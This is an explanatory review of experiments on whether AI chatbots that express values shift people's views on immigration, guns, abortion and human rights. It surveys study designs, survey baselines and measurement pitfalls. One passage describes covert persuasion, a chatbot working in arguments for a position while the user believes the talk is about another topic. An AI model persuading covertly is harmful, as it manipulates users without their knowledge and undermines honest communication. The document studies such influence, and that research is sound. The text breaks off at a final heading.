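# Whether AI systems that express values change people's political and human-rights attitudes

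## What does it mean for an AI system to express values, and for a user's attitude to shift?

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. Companies use language models to build chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Grok, and writing assistants, which suggest the next words of an email or essay. People ask these systems about political issues such as immigration, gun laws and abortion, and the answers sometimes favour one side, either openly or through which points come first and which are missing. Political scientists, psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments to test whether reading such answers changes people's views. Those experiments are hard to compare without defining a few terms, because "values", "influence" and "shift" each cover several different things.

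### Attitudes and values

An attitude is a person's favourable or unfavourable view of something specific, as reported by that person in a survey. For example, someone who supports a law that would require a background check for every gun sale in the United States, including sales between private individuals, has a favourable attitude towards that law. A researcher can measure how favourable it is by asking for a whole number from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). In online surveys, respondents usually choose the number with a slider.

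A value is a general principle about what matters or what is right, such as the belief that harming one person to save others is wrong. This principle bears on many attitudes, including those towards torturing a suspect to find a bomb, shelling a town to shorten a war, and running a drug trial that puts a few patients at risk. But it does not settle them. Two people who hold the principle can still disagree about the drug trial if one thinks that a volunteer who accepts a risk has not suffered the kind of harm it forbids.

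A person's attitude can change without a change in the values behind it. Suppose a gun owner prizes personal liberty and opposes a background-check law. A chatbot tells him that most checks take a few minutes, and he decides the law is acceptable. He has changed a belief about the facts but kept his values. Or the conversation might bring up the safety of children, which he already cared about but had not connected with private gun sales. Or he might stop thinking that liberty matters much, which would be a change in his values. His support for the law, as marked on a survey slider, rises in all three cases, so researchers can't tell from that rating alone which change occurred. To show that an AI system changed a person's values, they have to ask about those values directly.

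Human-rights statements don't fit neatly into either category. "Nobody should ever be tortured" has the form of a general principle, but researchers typically measure agreement with it on a scale, as they do support for a law.

An AI system expresses a value when its output favours one side of a question on which people disagree about what matters or what is right. The experiments can leave open whether the system holds that value in anything like the way a person does, because users see only the text.

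### Four ways an AI system can express values

The background-check law can serve as the example throughout.

An AI system can express values through a political leaning it acquired in training. Developers choose the text a model learns from, then train it further by rewarding some kinds of answer over others. Either step can create a leaning that nobody intended. For example, a user might ask a chatbot for the main arguments about background checks on private gun sales and get four paragraphs in favour and one sentence against.

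A test from October 2026 suggests how strongly a model can tilt toward one party. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American election races. The researchers asked about each race three times, let the models search the web, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. The journalist 林承志 (2026) reports in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in about 97% of the answers that named a major-party candidate, and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in about 92%. Those shares exclude refusals, which made up 313 of GPT's 1,437 answers and 375 of Grok's.

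The researchers reached the models through the developer interface. Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, reports that the consumer apps declined the same question and that an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the test does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Parikh said that simple prompts later got the apps to give recommendations that largely matched the test results. The test is good evidence that the underlying models lean politically, but weak evidence about how often an ordinary user notices. A general leaning also need not carry over to every policy. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that models agreed most with the left on a Swiss voter questionnaire but most with centre parties on real Swiss referendum questions.

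Whoever sets up a chatbot for others to use can assign it a position, usually in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) did this in *The AI's Poker Face*, an experiment on feminism. Their prompt named the position that the model supported and added, "We would like you to maintain your stance, if tenable." It did not tell the model to persuade anyone. A similar prompt about gun law would tell the model that it supports background checks on all sales. If a user then asked how the law would treat a rifle passed from father to son, the model would explain the rules and add that the check is worth the inconvenience.

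The same issue arises in real products. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in July that new instructions in Grok's system prompt told it to assume some information from the media was biased, and that users blamed the change for a renewed tilt to the right.

The system prompt may contain **an instruction to persuade**, which tells the model to change the user's mind. The chatbot then asks why the user opposes a background-check law, answers each objection, and returns to the law when the conversation drifts. Researchers call this overt persuasion when the chatbot argues openly for a position on a set topic. The same instruction could also produce more covert persuasion, in which the user believes the conversation is about hunting licences while the chatbot works in arguments for background checks.

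Only a model that is trying to persuade aims to change the user's opinion, but in a real conversation it is hard to distinguish from a model that is holding a stance. A model with an assigned stance will produce many arguments if it talks about that topic for ten minutes. In the conversations that Frantzi and colleagues recorded, the model brought in facts or examples that the user had not mentioned in at least 88% of the cases where it had a stance to maintain. The two kinds of experiment differ in the wording of the instruction, and the user may not notice much difference.

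An AI system can express values by suggesting text that the user adopts. For example, someone writing to a state legislator types "Private gun sales should", the writing assistant offers "require the same background check as sales in a shop", and the writer accepts it with one key. The sentence now appears in the letter as the writer's own opinion, although nobody has argued for it and the writer may not have thought of the assistant as having a view. In a chat, by contrast, the user can read the chatbot's view and reject it without ever having put it forward.

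These four overlap in practice. The assistant's suggestion about gun sales may come from a leaning the model acquired in training or from a line in its system prompt, and an instruction to persuade may match or oppose the model's own leaning. The distinctions still matter because an experiment that instructs a chatbot to persuade shows what the technology can do when someone deliberately uses it to change attitudes, but not what happens to a person who asks a chatbot with a mild leaning to explain a bill.

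### How an experiment measures a shift

Comparing people who use a chatbot with people who don't would be misleading, because people choose which chatbots they use. If Grok's users were more conservative than ChatGPT's, Grok might have made them so, or conservatives might prefer Grok. Researchers avoid this problem through random assignment, which means letting chance decide which participants use the AI system. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average in age, party, temperament and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure.

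The control group consists of people randomly assigned not to use the AI system being tested, and what they do instead affects what the experiment measures. Frantzi and colleagues divided 616 people in the United Kingdom into four groups. Three groups held a spoken conversation with a model, which was assigned no stance in one group, the stance that feminism has not gone far enough in another, and the stance that it has gone too far in the third. The control group, 164 people, recorded a short statement of their own views. This design accounts for the possibility that putting one's thoughts into words might change them a little even without an AI system. Other researchers have the control group chat about an unrelated topic or with a neutral chatbot. Comparison with a group that does nothing measures the effect of the whole conversation, while comparison with a group that uses a neutral chatbot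 isolates the effect of the slant.

Participants usually answer the same question twice, before and after, and the first answers are the baseline. In the feminism experiment, the question was a 0-to-10 slider from "not far enough" to "too far". The control group also answers twice, because people's answers change a little on their own. If support for the background-check law rises from 5.0 to 5.6 among people who talked with a chatbot, and from 5.0 to 5.2 in the control group, the difference between the two rises, 0.4 points, is attributed to the chatbot and called the treatment effect.

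Researchers report such effects in several units, two of which are easy to confuse. If the share of people who support a law goes from 50% to 54%, it has risen by four percentage points (or by 8%, since four is 8% of fifty). But some researchers measure attitudes on sliders from 0 to 100 and call each step on the slider a percentage point too. A four-point rise in the average answer on such a slider does not mean that four people in a hundred changed sides. Everyone may have moved slightly without anyone changing sides.

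The other unit is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. If half of a group answers 4 and the other half 5, the standard deviation is 0.5. If half answers 0 and the other half 10, it is 5. At the start of the feminism experiment, the average answer was 4.70 and the standard deviation was 2.68, so people's answers varied widely. On that question, a shift of half a point would be about 0.19 standard deviations.

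Dividing a shift in attitude by the standard deviation lets researchers compare a result from an eleven-point slider with one from a seven-point agreement scale. But the size of the standardized shift also depends on how closely people already agree. A half-point shift is 0.5 standard deviations where people agree closely and the standard deviation is 1, but less than half that where the standard deviation is above 2.

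### Four outcomes that are easily confused

"The chatbot changed people's attitudes" can describe quite different events. The numbers below are ratings that four imaginary people give the background-check law before and after using a chatbot.

| | Before | After: the average moves | After: people move apart | After: people move towards the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
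| Carla | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Dev | 8 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

A change in the group's average means that the group as a whole has become more or less favourable to the law. Most experiments report this change first, and it is the natural measure if the worry is that a slanted system pulls the public in one direction. It does not show whose attitudes changed, or by how much. A rise of half a point could mean that half the people went up by one point, or that one person in ten went up by five.

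Individuals can also move in opposite directions while the average stays the same. A chatbot that flatters its users by telling both supporters and opponents of the law that they are right could move Carla's and Dev's answers up and Ana's and Ben's down. A researcher who looked only at the average would report no effect, even though all four people had changed their answers and now disagreed more than before. Some movement in both directions is noise and also appears in control groups.

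Movement towards the middle also leaves this group's average unchanged, but it brings people closer together. It might come from a chatbot that gives everyone the best case for the other side. It might also mean that people have become less sure, since a 5 on the slider can mean either a considered middle position or no firm view. It therefore helps to ask about certainty separately, as Frantzi and colleagues did after their conversations. The average stays the same only because these four people started out evenly balanced. If most of a group begins at 8 or 9, as can happen with a popular law, movement towards the middle lowers the average, and the result looks just like successful persuasion against the law.

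A change in behaviour, such as voting differently, giving money, signing a petition or writing to a legislator, is different from a change on the slider. Dev, who goes from 8 to 9, would presumably have voted for background checks anyway. Ben, who goes from 4 to 5, might now stay at home instead of voting against them, or he might still vote against them, and the slider doesn't show which. Behaviour can also change without any movement on the slider. The person who let a writing assistant finish the sentence about private gun sales, and then sent the letter, has lobbied for the law even if their rating of it stays the same.

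## Where do people stand on immigration, guns, abortion and human rights before any AI is involved?

How far an AI system can move someone's answer depends partly on where the answer starts, since a person who already marks 10 on a 0-to-10 slider can't go any higher. In *Bridging America's Divide on Abortion, Guns and Immigration*, Belot and Briscese (2022) had 2,507 Americans use such sliders to respond to three contested policies and five human-rights statements, then offered them short recordings of strangers who disagreed with them. No AI system took part, so the results provide a baseline and a human comparison for AI experiments, but no direct evidence about AI.

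### The wording of the sliders

Each policy slider ran between two opposed positions. Belot and Briscese reused the items in *Survey 6* (2024), which contains their full wording. The table shows that wording beside the 2022 answers.

| | Immigration | Gun laws | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words | "Legal immigrants in the United States today" | "Current gun laws in the United States are" | "In most cases, abortion should be" |
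| Label at 0 | "Burden the country by taking jobs, health care and housing" | "Too strict" | "Illegal" |
| Label at 10 | "Strengthen the country through hard work and talent" | "Too lenient" | "Legal" |
| Average answer | 6.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Share answering 0 to 4 | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Average distance from 5 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

Someone who marks 10 on the gun slider thinks the present laws are too lenient and presumably wants stricter ones, so a high number on these sliders doesn't mean approval. The gun slider in the 2022 study also labelled its midpoint "about right", so a 5 means the law should stay as it is. The abortion slider had no midpoint label, so a 5 on it is ambiguous.

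The immigration item covers only whether legal immigrants help or harm the country. A respondent could mark 10 and still want the government to deport everyone who is in the country illegally, or to admit fewer people next year. If a chatbot changed this person's mind about deportation, their answer to this item might stay the same. The labels also combine several claims, so someone who thinks that immigrants work hard and also push up rents has no obvious place to put the marker.

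Respondents rated their agreement with each rights statement from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 10 ("strongly agree"). One statement began "No one shall be held in slavery or servitude" and also banned the slave trade. The property statement was "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his property". Two others gave everyone rights, one to "freedom of peaceful assembly and association" and the other to "life, liberty and security of person". The last was about taking part in cultural life, enjoying the arts and sharing in the benefits of science.

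This difference in format affects comparisons between the two kinds of item because some people tend to agree with almost any survey statement, especially one that sounds noble. This tendency raises scores on the rights statements but has little effect on a slider between "illegal" and "legal".

### Three policies with many people at the ends

Most people did not answer near the middle of the slider, although the average for each of the three policies is fairly close to it. On abortion, 18% marked 0 and about 25% marked 10. The standard deviation was therefore high, at 3.8, when the maximum possible on this slider is 5. On immigration, 25% marked 10. Answers on gun laws were the least extreme, with 16% marking 5 and about 60% marking something higher.

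Party explains a good deal of the spread, so an average of 5.6 or 6.4 describes few people in either party. Belot and Briscese chose the topics partly from polls by the research company Ipsos. In 2019, 75% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans said abortion should be legal in most or all cases. In another Ipsos poll from before the pandemic, 62% of Republicans wanted the country to admit fewer immigrants, against about 25% of Democrats. In 2017, 65% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans wanted gun laws to be a lot stricter.

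The 2022 answers also come from a single week, 4 to 8 April, when Belot and Briscese ran the survey. On 24 June the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had recognised a constitutional right to abortion, and Congress passed a gun-control bill in the same week. Events like these can change people's minds, but they can also change what a question is about. The gun slider refers to "current" laws, so someone who wanted modestly stricter rules in April might have moved towards "about right" in July without changing their mind, because the rules had changed.

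For this reason, the 2022 averages may not reflect American opinion in late 2026, and an AI experiment needs to measure its own participants' baseline attitudes. The large groups at both ends of the abortion slider are probably more stable than the exact averages, because they follow party lines.

### Why agreement on rights can fall but hardly rise

More than 80% of participants marked 8 or higher on each of the five rights statements. Belot and Briscese picked these statements because people agreed about them, so the result doesn't show that Americans agree about human rights in general.

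Belot and Briscese started from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly proclaimed in 1948. They took the 14 shortest of its 30 articles to keep the survey brief. A representative sample of 325 Americans then rated their agreement with these articles, and with ten rules of etiquette, on a scale from 0 to 10. Belot and Briscese kept the five rights statements and five etiquette rules that the largest share of people scored above 7 or below 3. They also checked that Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly on these.

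This procedure made sense for their purpose, which was to find common ground between people who disagree about policy, but it means the 80% figure can't be applied to human rights in general. For instance, the Declaration includes rights to seek asylum from persecution and to medical care, and both relate to current disputes between the parties.

When statements are selected for consensus, the slider can understate increases in support because many people already give the highest rating. For example, if 100 people rate the statement on peaceful assembly, and sixty mark 10, fifteen mark 9, ten mark 8 and fifteen mark 5, their average is 8.9. If a chatbot then makes everyone more supportive by an amount worth one point on the slider, only the forty people below 10 can raise their ratings, so the average rises by 0.4. If it instead makes everyone less supportive by the same amount, all 100 can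 lower their ratings, and the average falls by a full point.

Researchers call this a ceiling effect, where a scale fails to show an increase because most people already answer near its top. In the imaginary group, the average could rise by at most 1.1 points, even if the chatbot persuaded everyone to support free assembly as strongly as the scale allows.

The policy sliders have much less of this problem. On abortion, 25% of people are at 10 and 18% are at 0, so a one-point push towards "legal" would raise the average by 0.75, and a one-point push towards "illegal" would lower it by 0.82. An experiment on abortion can therefore detect movement in either direction about equally well.

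So if people talk to a chatbot that champions human rights and their ratings stay flat, that is weak evidence about whether the chatbot influenced them. A fall would be easy to detect, but it could come from careless answers, since a person who first answered 10 can only err downward the second time. A control group should show the same drift. Someone might also go from 10 to 8 on peaceful assembly after thinking for the first time about a march during an epidemic. This person has noticed an exception, which is different from caring less about the right.

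### Rights in principle and rights for people one dislikes

Research going back to the 1950s indicates that people's support for a right in general doesn't determine what they think about particular cases, so the ceiling matters more than it otherwise would.

Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, interviewed random samples of registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. They asked about general principles, such as "The minority should be free to criticize majority decisions," and between 94.7% and 98.0% of the voters agreed with each one. They then asked about ten concrete cases that follow from those principles, including whether an admitted Communist should be free to give a speech in the city in favour of Communism, whether someone should be free to give a speech against churches and religion, and whether the people should let a Communist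 take office if he legally won the election for mayor.

Agreement did not reach 90% on any of the ten statements. On six of them, opinion in both Ann Arbor and Tallahassee was closer to an even split than to unanimity. Majorities in both cities would have barred a Communist from running for mayor, and from taking office if legally elected. In Tallahassee, 42.0% thought a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Education made the biggest difference, but even among the highly educated voters of Ann Arbor, 75.8% would have let only taxpayers vote in a referendum on a tax-funded project. Yet nearly everyone had endorsed an equal chance for every citizen to influence policy.

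Prothro and Grigg argue that voters who would silence a Communist speaker are probably reacting to Communism and not to free speech, since they endorse free speech in general. People can care about a principle and still make an exception for something they strongly dislike. This explanation is more charitable than calling them hypocrites or saying they agree with fine phrases without thinking. People's answers also didn't match their behavior. A few months before the interviews, a Black candidate had campaigned for mayor of Tallahassee, and white residents made no effort to obstruct him.

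These percentages come from two university towns during the Cold War, so they may not apply to other places or to today. But surveys elsewhere have found the same gap. The political scientist Herbert McClosky surveyed several thousand Americans in the 1950s, including people active in politics, and published the results in 1964. According to the lecture slides *The original democracy scale and its re-application*, he found overwhelming support for abstract principles among both the general public and the political class, but much lower support for specific applications.

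PIPA's *25-Nation Poll Finds Worldwide Support for Principles in Universal Declaration* (2008) showed broad agreement with the Declaration's principles, but the public in a few countries backed away from them under difficult conditions, such as a risk of political instability. Political scientists have also spent decades tracking Americans' political tolerance, meaning their willingness to let others openly express disagreeable views (Mutz, *Freedom of Speech in the Post-Floyd Era*, 2024).

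The five statements that Belot and Briscese used are all general. If the assembly item had asked whether the political group a person dislikes most should be free to march down that person's street, answers would probably have spread across the whole slider, and an AI system could then have moved them up or down. This might be the better test of whether a chatbot affects support for human rights, since the groups that need protection are usually the disliked ones. The general statement is still worth including because it can detect a drop in support.

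### What happened when people heard the other side

The rest of Belot and Briscese's experiment shows how much people's answers on these policies change when a human argues with them. In 2021 they had a separate group of Americans each record about a minute of their views on whichever of the three policies they felt most strongly about. They kept 47 recordings that were long enough, clear enough and free of swearing.

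The 2,507 participants in the main survey marked all the sliders first. Belot and Briscese then offered them one recording per policy, each from a person with the opposite view, and told them they could skip any or all of the recordings. Just before the recordings, 838 people read that the speakers strongly agreed with the five rights statements, with average ratings between 9 and 10. Another 827 read much the same about five rules of etiquette, such as saying "thank you" and waiting one's turn in line. The 842 people in the control group saw a blank page with a button.

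The experiment can isolate the effect of reading about common ground, but not the effect of the recordings, because all three groups could listen to them.

About 69% of participants chose to listen to all three recordings, although Belot and Briscese required only five seconds of listening and the participant's own report that they had heard some of it. Reading about common ground made no difference to how much people listened.

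Afterwards, about 10% of participants said their view on a given policy had changed. These people moved by 2.0 to 2.7 points on average, depending on the policy and what they had read beforehand, which is a lot for one minute of audio. But the overall average stayed at 6.6 on immigration and 6.4 on guns, and went from 5.6 to 5.5 on abortion. The standard deviations did not change.

The design partly explains this. Everyone heard the side they opposed, so supporters of legal abortion who were persuaded would become less supportive, persuaded opponents would become more supportive, and the two shifts would cancel out in the average. But if that were the full explanation, people should have ended up closer to the middle.

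To check for this, Belot and Briscese calculated what they call firmness, the distance between a person's answer and 5, so answers of 2 and 8 both have a firmness of 3. If one person in ten had moved 2.5 points towards the middle, average firmness would have dropped by 0.25. Across the whole sample, it changed by about 0.02 or less on each policy. Some of the people who changed must therefore have moved away from the middle or crossed it. For example, a person who moves from 10 to 0 has a firmness of 5 both times.

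Belot and Briscese also report an average change in views of about 0.35 points for each policy, which is easy to misread as a net shift in one direction. It can't be, given that the averages barely moved. The figure is the average size of people's moves regardless of direction, with everyone who stayed put counted as zero. Fourteen people in a hundred moving by 2.5 points each would produce it. (That is rather more than the 10% in the text, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

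Read this way, the number can serve as a rough comparison for AI experiments. If every one of those moves had been towards the speaker's position, the average participant would have moved by about 0.35 points, or 0.1 standard deviations. Some people moved the other way, so the true figure for changes that people noticed in themselves must be lower.

Reading about common ground had a small effect on how firm people's answers were, and only on some topics. On abortion, firmness fell relative to the control group by 0.064 points among people who read about shared support for rights, and by 0.079 among those who read about etiquette. Belot and Briscese take this as evidence that stressing common ground can reduce polarization. But a drop of 0.064 points is equivalent to about six people in a hundred moving one point towards the middle, and more than half of each difference comes from the control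 group, whose answers became slightly firmer. On immigration, the etiquette message lowered firmness by 0.058 points, a difference that chance alone would produce about 6% of the time, and the rights message had no detectable effect. Neither message had a clear effect on guns.

If learning that an opponent says "please" softens people at least as much as learning that the opponent rejects slavery, then agreement on human rights has no special power to bring people together on abortion, and any shared habit might work. Belot and Briscese also report that the abortion effect came from people who began with extreme views, but the analysis is hard to trust. It counts only 428 people as extreme, defined as answering 0 to 2 or 8 to 10, when more than 1,000 participants had marked 0 or 10.

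Among those who did not change their minds, roughly half said they already knew the arguments, and between 40% and 46% said they found them unconvincing. A recording can do little about either problem because it can't find out what the listener already knows or reply to an objection, whereas a chatbot can try to do both.

All of these before-and-after figures can miss changes that people didn't notice, because Belot and Briscese showed the policy slider a second time only to people who said their view had changed. For everyone else, the "after" answer is a copy of the "before" answer. A participant who drifted from 7 to 6 without noticing therefore counts as not having moved. Small shifts of this kind are what one might expect from an AI system that has a mild leaning and never argues for it.

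The procedure also removes the random variation between two answers to the same question, so the distribution looks more stable than it would if everyone had answered again. But some people may have reported a change because they wanted to seem open-minded. In the feminism experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, by contrast, everyone answered the slider twice, whether or not they thought they had changed. A shift of a third of a point in that experiment would include random variation and changes people hadn't noticed, both of which are almost absent from a shift of that size in Belot and Briscese's data.

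## How do researchers tell a real shift from a change in the numbers?

Suppose 1,000 Americans take part in an experiment on abortion. Researchers randomly assign half of them to a chatbot that favours legal abortion and the other half to one that talks about gardening. Everyone marks their view on the 0-to-10 abortion slider before and after the chat. The average rises from 5.6 to 6.2 in the abortion group and from 5.6 to 5.7 in the gardening group. The researchers' estimate of how much the abortion chatbot changed people's answers depends on which of these four averages they collect and compare.

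### Three designs

An after-only design ignores the first answers and compares 6.2 with 5.7, an effect of 0.5 points. Random assignment makes this comparison fair, but it is still imprecise. Belot and Briscese found a standard deviation of 3.8 on this slider. With that spread and 500 people per group, two groups that had the same conversation would typically differ by about a quarter of a point by chance. A researcher with only the later answers couldn't tell whether the abortion group had started out a little more liberal.

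Without a control group, researchers would see only a rise from 5.6 to 6.2, or 0.6. That rise includes the effects of everything else that happened between the two answers, such as a news story or a second, more careful reading of the question. The gardening group shows that 0.1 of the rise would have happened anyway.

A before-and-after design with a control group subtracts one change from the other. Researchers call the result a difference-in-differences:

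effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)
= (6.2 − 5.6) − (5.7 − 5.6) = 0.5

In practice, many researchers fit a regression instead:

later answer = a + b × exposure + c × earlier answer + error

Exposure is 1 for people who talked about abortion and 0 for the rest. The treatment effect, b, is the expected gap between the second answers of two people who gave the same first answer and then had different conversations. Setting c to 1 makes b the difference-in-differences. Estimating c from the data is usually better, because people whose first answer is far from the average tend to answer closer to it the second time. In their feminism experiment, Frantzi and colleagues used a version of this regression that also let the effect depend on people's initial attitudes.

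### The same half point in different units

An effect of half a point on a slider where answers have a standard deviation of 3.8 is 0.5 ÷ 3.8, or about 0.13 standard deviations. On a slider from 0 to 100, the same answers would have a standard deviation of 38 and the effect would be 5 points, which sounds larger but is still about 0.13 standard deviations.

The same half-point shift would be 0.33 standard deviations on a human-rights statement with a standard deviation of 1.5. A reader who saw only the standardised figures would conclude that the chatbot was two and a half times as persuasive on rights as on abortion, although people moved the marker equally far on both. When two items use the same slider, comparing the raw points as well helps avoid this mistake.

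The result also depends on which standard deviation researchers divide by. They usually use the spread of people's answers, but some use the spread of people's changes, which is much smaller when most people stay near their first answer. If the two answers correlate at 0.9, the spread of changes on the abortion slider is about 1.7, and the same half-point shift becomes 0.29 standard deviations.

### What the first answer buys, and what it costs

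Most of the variation in later answers comes from differences between people that existed before the experiment. Adjusting for the first answer removes much of it. If the correlation between the two answers is r, the regression multiplies the error variance by 1 − r². At r = 0.8, that leaves 36% of the variance, and the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) falls from 0.24 to 0.14 points. The 95% confidence interval around the half-point effect narrows from 0.03–0.97 to 0.22–0.78.

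Subtracting each person's first answer from their second gives a less precise estimate than a regression that adjusts for the first answer. Subtraction multiplies the variance by 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two answers, so at r = 0.8 the variance is 40% of what it would be using the second answers alone. If r is below 0.5, subtraction makes the estimate noisier than ignoring the first answers.

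Attitudes on familiar topics can be very stable over a single session. In the control group of the feminism experiment, attitudes before and after the session correlated at 0.94. Adjusting for the first measurement would then cut the error variance to about 12% of what it would otherwise be, and an experiment that measured attitudes only afterward would need more than eight times as many people to be as precise. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because a conversation that moves some people and not others lowers the correlation among those who had it.

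Many researchers used to avoid asking people's views before an experiment as well as after it, because they feared the first question would change the result. A person who has just marked 3 may mark 3 again to look consistent, or may work out what the experiment is about. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs with and without a first question in six studies and found that the results tended to be the same. Dozens of later experimenters cited it to justify asking twice.

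In a larger test, asking people a question before the treatment as well as after it shrank the treatment effect by about 20% on average (confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%), and the effect was smaller in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six well-known experiments on three samples, 13,163 Americans in all, and randomly chose which questions each person answered twice. In one sample, telling people that foreign aid is about 1% of the federal budget raised support for it by the equivalent of 1.1 points on a 0-to-10 slider when they answered only afterwards, and by 0.7 when they had also answered before. Putting more questions between the two answers didn't reduce the shrinkage from asking beforehand.

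People's wish to be consistent is a plausible cause of the shrinkage, which was about 54% among those who could correctly say whether their answer had changed and close to zero among those who couldn't. But Jordan and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because they sorted people into these groups after the treatment, which can itself produce such a pattern.

They still recommend asking first in most cases, because it also cut the standard error by a median of 49%, about as much as quadrupling the sample would. Nobody in this work tested whether asking first shrinks the measured effect of conversations as it does with short texts. If it does, the half-point effect on abortion would have been about 0.6 without the first question. Asking twice is therefore unlikely to explain a large effect, though it may hide a small one.

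### When the chatbot always takes the other side

Many experimenters tell the chatbot to argue against whatever the participant first said. This is reasonable for testing whether people can change their minds, but it makes a simple before-and-after comparison misleading.

A person's answer on a given day is partly settled opinion and partly chance. Among people who mark 10, more are having an unusually high day than an unusually low one, so their second answers will be lower on average even if nothing happens in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the two answers correlate at r and the group's average is stable, the expected second answer is roughly

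average + r × (first answer − average)

On the abortion slider, with a mean of 5.6 and r = 0.9, people who first marked 10 will on average answer about 9.6 the second time, and people who first marked 0 will answer about 0.6. If a chatbot argued against legal abortion with everyone at 10 and for it with everyone at 0, each group would appear to move about half a point toward the chatbot's position even if it persuaded no one. Across a whole sample with answers as spread out as those in Belot and Briscese's survey, the false effect would be about a third of a point.

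Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) used this kind of design in *The persuasive power of large language models*. They had 403 Americans debate a chatbot that always opposed their first answer, and told some of them that it was American and others that it was Chinese, though everyone talked to the same model. Regression to the mean should be equal under both labels, so it should not affect the finding that the label made no difference. But it may account for some of the substantial attitude change in every condition, because the study had no group that went without the debate.

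*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports that participants who saw no warning about the chatbot moved 8.4 points towards its position on a 0-to-100 scale, but notes that such before-and-after changes "are not clean causal estimates of persuasion". Comparing people who did and didn't see a warning does give a clean estimate of the warning's effect. A comparison among people who started between 40 and 60 can also, in principle, give a clean estimate of persuasion, because the chatbot's side was chosen at random for them.

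Assigning sides at random to all participants solves the problem. Frantzi and colleagues did this, so any drift towards the middle was the same in every group, apart from chance differences. Researchers can also use a control group that has no relevant conversation. They measure how far each control participant moves from their starting view in the same way, and subtract that movement from the movement among participants who had the conversation.

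### Movement that isn't a shift

People often give a different answer when they see the same question twice. In three of the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, 30% of answers changed, counting treated and untreated people together. Half of the people whose answer changed said their view had stayed about the same, and another 11% said it had moved in the opposite direction from their answer. This suggests that Belot and Briscese missed many changes, because they showed the slider again only to people who said they had changed their mind.

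Random error in people's answers mostly cancels out in a signed average, which counts a one-point rise as +1 and a one-point fall as −1. It doesn't cancel out in an average of absolute changes, because both count as 1. Suppose nobody's attitude changes, but each answer differs from the person's true position by a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two such answers has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average size of that difference is about 1.13 points. A study could therefore report that "people moved by more than a point on average" even if the AI had no influence on anyone.

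Absolute change is also bad at detecting real shifts. If everyone in this group truly moved up by half a point, the signed average would rise by 0.5, but the average absolute change would rise only from 1.13 to 1.20.

If researchers suspect that a treatment moved people in opposite directions, they can compare how much the changes vary in the treated and control groups. Random variation in people's answers affects both groups, so extra spread in the treated group points to a real effect. Jordan and colleagues did this with an experiment that told some people which party favours importing prescription drugs from Canada. On a scale from 0 to 1, the message increased the standard deviation of changes by 0.058 among strong partisans and by 0.031 among people who only lean towards a party.

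### Sliders, single questions and missing people

If an online slider's marker starts at 5 and a hurried respondent clicks "next" without moving it, the computer may record a 5 that doesn't reflect their opinion. Random assignment puts about as many of these people in each group, so they shrink a measured effect rather than create one. If one person in ten leaves the marker at 5 both times, a half-point effect among the others shows up as 0.45. Starting the second slider at the person's earlier answer would be worse, because everyone who didn't move it would appear to have kept the same opinion.

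Respondents also tend to favour 0, 5 and 10, probably because these are easy to choose. Someone who rounds this way might stay at 5 while their opinion drifts, then jump to 10. The average over many people can still be about right, but one person's five-point jump doesn't necessarily mean their opinion changed dramatically. Coarse scales have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues offered six answers, 20 points apart, with no neutral option. An undecided person had to choose 40 or 60, and switching between them would count as 20 points of attitude change. When answers are already at the top of the scale, as on the human-rights statements, there may be no room for a rise.

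Averaging the answers to several questions reduces random error. If five questions measure the same attitude and their errors are independent, the average has less than half the error of a single answer. But a long set of questions before the conversation might fix people's positions in their minds. For this reason, Frantzi and colleagues asked only one question about feminism, alongside distractor questions about social media and climate change. In one of their two experiments, Orchinik and Rand averaged four questions about housing with a choice between two charities, scored as 0 or 100. A person who switched charities and changed nothing else would move 20 points on the combined scale, so researchers need to check each item as well as the average.

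Dropout is more dangerous because it can undo the random assignment. Suppose the chatbot on abortion annoys one participant in ten into closing the window, and those people would have moved two points against its position. The other nine in ten move half a point towards it. The true average effect is 0.25 points, but the researcher sees 0.5. Careful researchers therefore report how many people left each group. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9% left without a warning, 10.3% with a general warning, and 11.6% with a warning that also disclosed which side the chatbot would take. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the last one about 6% of the time. Dropping that group from the analysis barely changed the estimate.

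Exclusions after random assignment can have the same effect as dropout. Liu and colleagues removed 40 of their 443 participants for failing to recall what the experiment had shown them, and people who remember a debate may well differ from those who don't in how much it changed their attitudes. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* warns that the expected gain in precision from asking about attitudes first assumes that the design itself doesn't lose participants.

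### Are participants just being agreeable?

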